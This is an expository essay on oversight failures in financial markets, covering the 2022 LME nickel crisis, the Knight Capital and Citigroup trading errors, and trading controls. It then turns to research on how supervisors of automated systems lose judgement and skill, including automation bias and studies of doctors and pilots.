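Early that morning the static band constrained trading for the first time in any metal. The Hong Kong staff widened it in steps from $2,350 to $6,000. The Shanghai Futures Exchange had paused its own nickel contract after a 12 percent rise, and the Hong Kong staff asked London colleagues whether the LME should consider a pause too. A colleague replied that the LME did not do that. The Hong Kong staff also hesitated to suspend the bands, because "some prices could be crazily high" and might be errors. The London team told them that suspending the bands would be fine, since "we need to allow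 members to trade", and then suspended them several times during the day.

At 4 p.m. the Special Committee considered a price limit and decided against it. It worried about blocking a genuine price move, and the prevailing view was that the price would probably fall. That evening the LME told the FCA that it might still suspend the market and would review the situation between 8 and 9 the next morning. Trading would restart at 1 a.m., before that review. Nobody told the Hong Kong staff about the committee's discussion or asked them to phone if the price kept rising. In their handover email, the London staff described how they had suspended the bands and warned that "it could happen all over again".

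### The night of March 8

The main events, as the FCA and the Court of Appeal give them, were these:

| London time | Price per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | About $50,000 | Trading opens |
| 2:54 a.m. | $53,980 | Hong Kong staff send a second price alert to mailboxes that nobody monitors overnight |
| 3:38 a.m. | About $54,000 | They email managers in London to say they have widened the dynamic band |
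| 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | They suspend both bands |
| 5:04 a.m. | Over $60,000 | They email managers again to report the suspension |
| About 5:30 a.m. | Under $70,000 | Chamberlain wakes up and checks the market |
| About 5:50 a.m. | Over $70,000 | Chamberlain concludes that the market is disorderly |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaks at more than double Monday's close |
| 7:30 a.m. | About $80,000 | Senior managers meet and confirm that they will suspend trading |
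| 8:15 a.m. | Over $80,000 | The LME suspends the nickel market |
| 12:05 p.m. | No trading | The LME announces that it is cancelling all nickel trades since midnight |

Once the bands were off, the price rose $41,365 in 79 minutes, including a $5,300 jump between two trades eight seconds apart. Even after it was widened, the static band had limited movement to $6,000 an hour. At that pace the same rise would have taken almost seven hours, so the price could not have reached $100,000 until late morning, when managers would have been at work.

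The Hong Kong staff had managers' phone numbers but did not consider calling. Their training had covered error trades, malfunctioning algorithms and market abuse. Nobody had taught them that a rapid rise in price could itself be a sign of disorder, even if every order was genuine. The bands were rejecting orders that traders clearly meant to place, and the traders were phoning and emailing to complain. One member of the team later told the FCA that the price was "decided by the market, decided by the traders, not... us".

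The guidance on when to phone was vague. A manager told the FCA that management had avoided being "prescriptive" so that experienced staff could use their judgement. That policy is reasonable for staff who know what to look for, but here it left two people to judge a danger their training had not covered, without the information their managers had.

Responsibility extended beyond the two junior employees. The operations team had been suspending the bands in volatile markets since at least March 2021, and in October 2021 it warned in an incident report that this left the market exposed to errors. The LME had no written policy on the practice. Senior managers relied on the static band to meet their legal duty to control volatility. When an outside reviewer found in a January 2021 draft that the LME's controls would do little to restrain prices, the LME replied that the reviewer had overlooked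 the static band. The operations team was still suspending the bands when the LME later began to study whether they should be tighter.

The managers handling the crisis did not learn that the bands were off until about March 9. They could see the price on their screens, but nothing showed them that a safeguard had stopped working. The LME also kept no reliable record of the band settings. It did not tell the FCA about the bands' suspension until May 19, although the FCA had asked about the static bands on April 6.

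### What the delay cost

Within about 20 minutes of checking the market, Chamberlain concluded that it was disorderly. This suggests that a phone call at 4:49 could have led to a much earlier suspension, when the price was about 25 percent above Monday's close. The hedge fund Elliott Associates, which later sued the LME, had made its first trade of the morning only 26 minutes before 4:49.

But better night staffing might not have been enough. On Monday, with everyone at work, the same managers had let the price rise by about two-thirds because they thought the news from Ukraine explained it. Even on Tuesday, almost two and a half hours passed between Chamberlain's conclusion and the suspension. Managers aimed to stop trading before margin payments fell due at 9 a.m., and one proposed suspending it only if the price was still up at least 20 percent at 7:30. Meanwhile, traders kept making deals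 that the LME cancelled a few hours later.

At 9 a.m. Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives discussed what to do with these trades:

| Option | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Keep the trades and calculate margin from the new prices | Members would owe about $19.75 billion at once, and at least five would probably default |
| Keep the trades and calculate margin from Monday's closing price | Members would owe only $570 million more, but the clearing house would hold too little cash to guarantee trades at up to $100,000 |
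| Keep the trades but change their prices | Traders would be bound to prices they had not agreed to |
| Cancel the trades | Traders who had sold at high prices would lose their profits |

The managers were most afraid that several members would default together and set off what the head of the clearing house called a "death spiral". The clearing house would have had to take over those members' short positions and eventually buy nickel to close them, which would have raised the price and caused more defaults.

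Chamberlain chose to cancel the trades. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so he went back to Monday's close, the last point at which he considered the market sound. He therefore cancelled even the first trades of the morning, which were at prices close to Monday's. As in 2010, the decision-makers had to choose a cutoff after the event, but this time one person's choice applied to every trade.

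### The court cases

Elliott had bought options in 2021 that let it buy nickel at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne, so it could sell at a large profit on March 8. It said the cancellation cost it $456 million. The trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. The High Court ruled against both in November 2023. Only Elliott appealed, and it did not challenge the suspension itself.

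Elliott argued that the LME could cancel trades only under a published policy. The Court of Appeal held that the rule Elliott relied on concerned malfunctions in algorithmic trading, and that defining exceptional cases in advance might even be undesirable.

Elliott also argued that the LME should have heard from the traders who stood to lose. The judges were stricter on this point than the High Court, which had given the LME wide discretion over whether to consult anyone. They said a court must decide for itself whether a procedure was fair. But the decision was urgent, and the suspension notice had warned almost four hours earlier that the LME might reverse trades. Elliott could not point to anything it would have said that might have changed the result.

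The main alternative was to keep the trades and base margin on Monday's closing price. The court found that the clearing house had good reason to reject this, because it would still have had to honour trades at far higher prices if members defaulted.

Elliott's argument about the price bands is the most relevant to supervision. Elliott argued that Chamberlain should have found out what caused the rise, including that his own staff had suspended the bands. The court replied that this knowledge could not sensibly have changed his view that the market was disorderly. That seems right about the decision he faced at 9 a.m., because by then the trades had been made and the margin deadline had arrived, whatever had caused the rise. But if he had known at 5 a.m. that the bands were off, he could have had them switched back on.

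Elliott also claimed compensation under human rights law for the loss of its property. This was its only way to get damages, because British law otherwise exempts an exchange from damages for regulatory decisions unless it acts in bad faith. The court accepted that Elliott's trades could count as property, but held that they had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel them. In January 2025 the Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal, and LME's *Judicial review* reports that three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases.

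After the first ruling, Elliott said that traders could no longer be certain their trades would stand (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). This is a fair complaint about such a broad power, especially when the exchange rarely faces consequences for using it badly. But a fixed percentage would not have solved the LME's problem, because its members could not pay what they would owe. Chamberlain's authority was clearly more than nominal, since he reversed more than seven hours of trading in a world market and the courts, which had to decide only whether the decision was lawful, upheld it. The FCA dealt with the failures that had made it necessary.

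### The fine and the daily price limit

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. This was the FCA's first enforcement action against a British investment exchange. The regulator found that the LME had not trained its operations staff properly, had no adequate way to alert managers overnight, and had not set out when staff could suspend the bands. It did not consider the failings deliberate or reckless.

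The LME accepted the findings and acknowledged that its price had risen faster than it otherwise would have, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*. But it pointed out that the FCA had not found that the price bands could have prevented the underlying disorder. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) notes that the regulator did not need to decide whether the bands would have been sufficient. The LME's point is fair because the squeeze began in private contracts outside its market. However, the people with the power to stop the rise were asleep, so slowing it would have been valuable even if it had ended at the same price.

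The LME reopened the nickel market on March 16, 2022, with a daily price limit, which blocks trades at prices more than a set percentage above or below the previous close. According to *LME imposes price limits for the first time after nickel crisis*, the limit was at first 5 percent for nickel, and it was 15 percent for other base metals. The exchange later raised nickel's limit to 15 percent. It also made daily limits permanent (LME, 2023). Since June 2026 the limit for aluminium, copper, lead and zinc has been 12 percent, under LME's *Changes to daily price limits for lead and zinc base metal contracts* (2026).

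Nickel closed at $28,919 on the Friday before the March 2022 crisis. A 15 percent daily limit would have capped the price at about $33,300 on Monday and $38,200 on Tuesday. The limit would have applied at 4:49 a.m. without anyone having to make a phone call or recognise that the market was disorderly.

The LME has also restricted its staff's freedom to remove safeguards. Its *Price Bands and other Volatility Control Mechanisms* describes the bands and the daily limit as "designed to be operational at all times" during trading hours. The LME now allows changes to the static bands during the day only in exceptional circumstances. It kept nickel trading closed in Asian hours until March 2023. Members now report large private positions every week, so managers can notice a developing squeeze earlier.

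When the price hits a daily limit, people who would accept a more extreme price can't trade on the exchange, and the last price no longer shows what the metal is worth. The Special Committee had foreseen this problem when it rejected a daily limit on March 7, 2022. On March 24, eight days after trading resumed, the LME recorded nickel's closing price as disrupted because of the limit.

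## Warnings, overrides and stop switches inside trading firms

An exchange such as the London Metal Exchange can act on a faulty order only after it arrives. The firm that sends the order can stop it earlier, and regulators require firms to have controls for this. Staff at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 received warnings in time to prevent a large loss but did not act on them.

### How a firm supervises its algorithms

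When a firm wants to buy 100,000 shares, an algorithm usually divides this "parent order" into many small "child orders" and sends them to exchanges over minutes or hours. The firm can check the trade at several points.

Before an order leaves the firm, software compares it with preset limits. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, lists limits on an order's price, value and number of shares, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how often an algorithm can repeat itself. An order that passes a threshold set below the limit triggers a soft warning, which the trader can dismiss. If the order exceeds the limit itself, a hard block stops it, and the trader cannot override the block.

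Staff monitor an algorithm while it trades, with the help of automatic alerts. EU rules require this monitoring from both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who are independent of the trader. ESMA does not count the head of the trader's own desk as independent, and considers that an IT department lacks the power to challenge a trader.

The last resort is a stop switch, which cancels an algorithm's orders and prevents new ones. It can't undo completed trades, so its value depends on how soon somebody uses it.

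### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm, accounted for about 10 percent of trading in American-listed shares. It had written new code for the router that sent its orders to exchanges because the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for small investors' orders on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

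The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so orders for the new program would start the old function on the eighth server.

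From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the open, the old function handled 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for them, with no working counter to stop it. Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, according to the SEC's (2013) announcement. It ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and lost more than $460 million on them.

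### What Knight's staff tried

At the open, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached more than 3,000 times that, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so staff had to know it already. The screen also produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account received trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

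The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers started running Power Peg too. The team had reason to suspect the new code because the system failed on the day it was launched, but they were testing this guess on a system that was losing the firm millions of dollars a minute.

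Knight's staff could not have reviewed 1,500 orders a second, but they could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router. Even if they had taken five minutes to decide, the loss at the average rate would have been about $50 million instead of $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and had not told technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system. The staff tried to understand the problem first, as is normal when fixing software, while the losses grew.

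An automatic limit would have been quicker still. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had never linked the router to a limit of this kind.

### A warning box with 711 messages

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The FCA later published a detailed account of what happened, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.

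The trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value, but its price feed was not working. The system therefore multiplied the units by minus one, and the field showed minus 58 million, which looked close enough to what the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

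At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft. It showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading them all meant scrolling through about 40 screens. The most important soft warning, meant to flag a basket worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price data, it showed only that the total could not be found. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and overrode them without scrolling down. A second box then showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

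The regulators' figures show what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop orders before they leave the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Orders start trading, but automatic controls suspend them | 242 | $163 billion |
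| Orders are still active when the trader cancels them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The 65 hard-block messages concerned only 58 orders, presumably because some orders exceeded the limits on both value and number of shares. The last four values add up to $442.6 billion, $1.4 billion less than the original basket. Citigroup actually sold $1.4 billion, which may explain the difference, but it could also be due to rounding.

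Hard blocks therefore stopped 56 percent of the basket by value without anyone having to read them. Automatic suspensions stopped another 37 percent, but only after those orders had started trading. The $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold was 0.3 percent of the basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

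The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with normal trading volume, so it sold only about $100 million a minute. An algorithm designed to sell immediately could easily have sold far more before anyone noticed, causing more damage.

### Why live monitoring was slow

The desk that normally monitored these orders was away on scheduled leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. At 8:48, eight minutes before the warnings appeared, it handed over to a desk that usually dealt with outside clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order worth more than $25 million. The monitoring system showed that all these orders came from the same trader. But the staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market. They phoned other desks and checked the news for an explanation, and did not connect the fall with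 Citigroup's own orders.

A separate risk team monitored the firm's trading, but its system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The firm's risk system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell, and the position was growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders and succeeded at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the orders had started trading.

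Filtering alerts to reduce their number didn't help here. The covering desk received an alert for every large order and the risk team received only a few, but neither recognised the problem in time. A single alert giving the total value of one trader's orders would probably have been more useful to both.

### Why traders dismiss warnings

Citigroup's traders had reason to expect most warnings to be unimportant. In November 2020 a trader on the same type of desk closed the same kind of warning box while trading a $12.5 million basket, and explained afterwards that it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. This time the warning was correct, because a software update had mistakenly applied a price limit to the orders, and the firm made a small loss. Internal reviews that year also found that managers in Citigroup's share-trading business did not monitor traders'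 overrides of soft warnings.

Suppose one warning in 1,000 concerns a serious mistake. A trader who dismisses them all will be right 999 times and will get faster at dismissing them. People who approve the actions of AI agents can develop the same habit. Adding warnings makes the habit worse unless the new ones are more accurate than the existing ones.

ESMA recommends that traders should have to take an active step to dismiss a soft warning, such as retyping the order's details. This could have worked at Citigroup if the trader had needed to enter the total value in dollars. The trader would have typed $58 million, and the software could have compared that with the $196 billion basket. But if the trader had needed to enter the quantity, they would probably have typed 58 million again and confirmed the mistake.

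Staff can also wrongly assume that nothing is wrong because they have received no warning. In May 2021 Citigroup's order router sent an exchange more than a million orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second. A software bug had disabled the router's check for duplicate orders four months earlier. The alert to monitoring staff depended on that check, so they received no warning, and the exchange spotted the problem. Similarly, in 2022 nothing on the LME managers' screens showed that the price bands were off.

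### What the rules require

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule for brokers with direct access to American exchanges. Their controls must systematically prevent erroneous orders and any that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. A screen that only shows a person what has already happened does not satisfy the rule. According to SEC staff guidance, the broker must, with limited exceptions, have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards. The final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), also requires a review at least once a year and an annual certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply.

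Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error, it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The chief executive did not notice the error. He had received a report in which eight senior employees gave certifications with a similar error. All of them believed that Knight complied. In its reviews, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

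The chief executive could have refused to sign the certificate but had little information to justify doing so, which made it close to a formality, though nobody involved seems to have acted in bad faith. Knight had a better opportunity to check its systems in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not examine whether others could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

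The EU's main rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. It must monitor its algorithms in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds. Its compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and be in contact with the people who can use the stop switch.

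Each year the firm must assess its own systems, controls and compliance, and issue a validation report. ESMA expects the firm to go through the regulation article by article and explain whether it complies with each. Risk staff are mainly responsible for the assessment, and senior management must approve it. This is more demanding than a signed statement, but a firm can still miss a danger it has not thought to include.

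It is also easier to check that a firm has a stop switch than that it is ready to use one. In 2018 Citigroup's internal auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave the bank unable to properly monitor when staff activated a stop switch and when trading resumed.

### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All of them had adequate controls on outgoing orders, and many used internal servers that blocked any order that broke a limit. Self-assessments had improved since the regulator's previous review in 2018.

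Supervision of these controls was weaker. Some firms' compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it effectively, and some had a weak understanding of their firm's controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for a control. Some self-assessments left out whole requirements, including the one on training compliance staff. At some firms, a few employees had to investigate large numbers of alerts about possible market abuse. Other firms randomly rechecked closed alerts, which is a good way to find out whether staff are dismissing real problems.

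ESMA reached a similar conclusion about the EU after it and national regulators reviewed firms' controls in 2024. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but the way they implemented and managed them was "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA organised the review in response to the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices, evidently the one during Citigroup's sales.

Neither review shows how often controls fail in practice, and ten firms is a small sample. Having controls is also a fairly weak standard. In May 2022, Citigroup had hard blocks, soft warnings, automatic suspensions and two monitoring teams, but the trader still had to find the mistake.

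ESMA's 2026 briefing gives firms much more specific, though non-binding, guidance. It states that hard blocks are mandatory and soft warnings are strongly recommended. A trader must not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order. Firms should also check the combined size of child orders against the parent order, which would have caught Knight's endless orders very early.

In the briefing, ESMA also says that a firm is engaged in algorithmic trading even if a trader approves its orders before they go to an exchange, because the computer has still decided something about each order, such as its price or timing. The firm therefore needs the same controls with or without human approval. ESMA also warns that small adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a major change that nobody has tested, and raises this risk specifically for trading systems that use AI.

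### Hard blocks or human discretion

The Citigroup case is strong evidence for hard blocks. From 2013 the firm's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, later set at $4 billion, but the European desk did not. Another hard block rejected orders larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading, but it did not cover orders that passed through the firm's algorithms. The FCA found that either block would have stopped the entire basket if it had applied. Citigroup added both in Europe within 11 days of the incident. In 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling early.

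Hard blocks also stop a trader who enters an enormous order on purpose and would ignore a soft warning.

The main argument for discretion is that a fixed limit cannot distinguish a mistake from a large order the firm wants to place, and a limit that is sensible one day may be too tight on another. Citigroup used to suspend an order if the stock's price moved 5 percent after the order arrived. Staff reasonably raised this to 15 percent when markets became volatile in March 2020. But nobody reviewed the new limit for more than two years, and on May 2, 2022, the control suspended only eight orders. Elsewhere in the firm, traders changed a limit on an automated quoting system about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Letting people change limits can therefore weaken a hard block, just as letting them override it can.

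A hard block can also cause harm if it stops only part of a trade. In May 2018 Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent one order, for 2 million shares, before the auction closed. They did not see the rejected sale until afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Both the limit and the staff's attempt to work around it contributed to the loss.

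A person can also use knowledge that isn't built into any limit. Hundreds of alerts had failed to stop the $444 billion basket, but a trader cancelled it after recognising that the firm's position was the opposite of what it should have been. The trader had to know the purpose of the trade to recognise this.

ESMA's approach leaves some discretion to the firm, but not to the trader who wants to place the order. A trader can't release a blocked order, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit, and risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to the limit. This delays some legitimate trades, but probably not many if the limit is meant to catch gross mistakes. The $4 billion limit would have prevented the Citigroup incident even though it was almost 70 times the size of the basket the trader meant to sell.

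The argument for discretion is much stronger when someone wants to stop an algorithm. Stopping may leave customers' orders unfilled and the firm with a half-finished trade. But waiting for a full explanation can do much more harm, as it did at Knight, and the firm can usually restart the algorithm once it understands the problem.

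## What happens to supervisors' judgement and skill once the machine is as good

At Knight Capital and Citigroup, staff failed to notice in time that something had gone badly wrong. Supervisors have a different problem when the machine is usually right. They have to decide when to trust their own opinion over the machine's, and they get less practice at forming one.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

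Suppose a person and a machine answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether an order is a mistake. The person is right with probability h and the machine with probability q. Their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the person is:

h(1 − q) / [h(1 − q) + q(1 − h)]

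For 1,000 decisions, this gives:

| Person's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Only the person is right | Only the machine is right | Chance that the person is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 9 | 99 | About 8% |
| 80% (after losing skill) | 90% | 80 | 180 | About 31% |

When the supervisor and the machine are equally accurate, an override is as likely to cause an error as to prevent one. Suppose the machine improves to 99 percent accuracy while the supervisor stays at 90 percent, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 decisions, a supervisor who overrides the machine at every disagreement would prevent 9 errors and cause 99. The supervisor would do better never to override it, which would make their authority nominal even though they are as skilled as before.

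A disagreement is still a useful sign of a possible error. If the supervisor and the machine are each right 90 percent of the time, the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 90 of them are among the 180 cases where the two disagree. A supervisor with time to investigate those 180 cases could catch most of the machine's errors. Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange could do this when they had half a minute for an order, but not when a computer executed it in under a second.

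The formula treats all decisions alike, but sometimes the person knows something that the machine doesn't. If the person is right 99 percent of the time in such cases and the machine only 60 percent, the person is right in more than 98 percent of their disagreements. The Citigroup trader who cancelled the $444 billion basket, for example, knew what the trade was for. A veto can be valuable even if the machine is much better on average, as long as supervisors can recognise the cases where they know more. It is less valuable when the person and the machine rely on the same information. If both use the same faulty price feed, they will tend to be wrong together, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

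A veto that is usually wrong can also be justified if failing to stop costs much more than stopping needlessly. Suppose a supervisor who is right 90 percent of the time wants to stop a machine that is right 99 percent of the time. If stopping is correct in half of all decisions, the supervisor makes 11 needless stops for every useful one, so the veto is worthwhile if failing to stop costs more than 11 times as much as a needless stop. If only one decision in 100 calls for a stop, there are about 1,100 needless stops for every useful one, and the ratio of costs has to be about 100 times larger. Some ratios are that large. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, more than a great many short pauses would have cost.

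### Bainbridge's argument

The arithmetic takes the person's accuracy as given, but automation can reduce it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make its human operator more important and less capable at the same time. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument runs as follows:

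1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails.
2. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has only been watching may overcorrect, so that the process swings back and forth around its target.
3. Operators also need to know how the process behaves. They learn this by controlling it and seeing the results, and they remember it better if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
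4. A good decision depends on knowing what the process is doing at the moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.
5. Operators take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than they would on an ordinary day.
6. Watching is a poor way to stay ready, because even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

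It follows that the most reliable systems, which give operators the least practice, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge also argued that a person can't verify each of a computer's decisions as it happens, because companies install computers to decide faster and more accurately than people. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the person and the computer disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

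This argument is too strong for gross errors, since people could see that one cent was the wrong price for Accenture without being better than a computer at pricing the stock. It is much more convincing for small errors, because a designated market maker (DMM) can hardly tell that an opening price is 1 percent too low without working out what the price should have been.

Bainbridge also mentioned a concern that automated plants relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. If so, a company that tests its supervisors soon after automating may find nothing wrong, because the loss appears only when the hand-trained operators retire.

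### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means watching a machine less closely because it has been reliable. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Someone who is right 90 percent of the time should usually defer to a machine that is right 99 percent of the time. The bias is deferring without looking, or deferring even when the person has better information. It also undermines the arithmetic above, which assumes that the person forms an independent opinion. A supervisor who sees the machine's answer first and adopts it will rarely disagree, and the record will show two judgements although only the machine made one.

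Supervisors can also lose skill through sensible deference, without being lazy. A supervisor who is only as good as the machine has little reason to override it, so they do it less often and get less practice at making the decision. If the supervisor's accuracy then falls from 90 to 80 percent while the machine's stays at 90, their chance of being right in a disagreement falls from 50 to 31 percent, and deferring becomes even more sensible.

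Telling people to pay attention is a weak remedy. Bainbridge pointed out that managers often make operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

The most direct medical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

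Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so any additional growths the doctors missed were probably less dangerous ones.

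Chance is an unlikely explanation, but other changes at the clinics could account for the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long each examination took. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one.

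Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in the later period. Either these patients had fewer adenomas, or the AI did not fully make up for the skill the doctors had lost.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and urged caution about changes in patients and seasons. Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's authors, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

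Mori also worked on a later study that did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
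|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors did better while they were using the AI, but they gained no lasting skill from it and didn't clearly lose any. The study can't rule out a modest loss, partly because three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The group was also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

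The Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost attention rather than ability. Budzyń and colleagues cite experiments that fit this explanation, in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI and readers of mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help. A lapse of attention can do as much damage as a lost ability when a supervisor has to step in without notice, but it should be easier to reverse.

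### Pilots who had to fly by hand

Airline pilots have supervised automatic systems for decades, and researchers can test them in simulators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average.

The pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments reasonably well, even though only two at least sometimes practised flying without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots which way to steer. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks normally left to the automation. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

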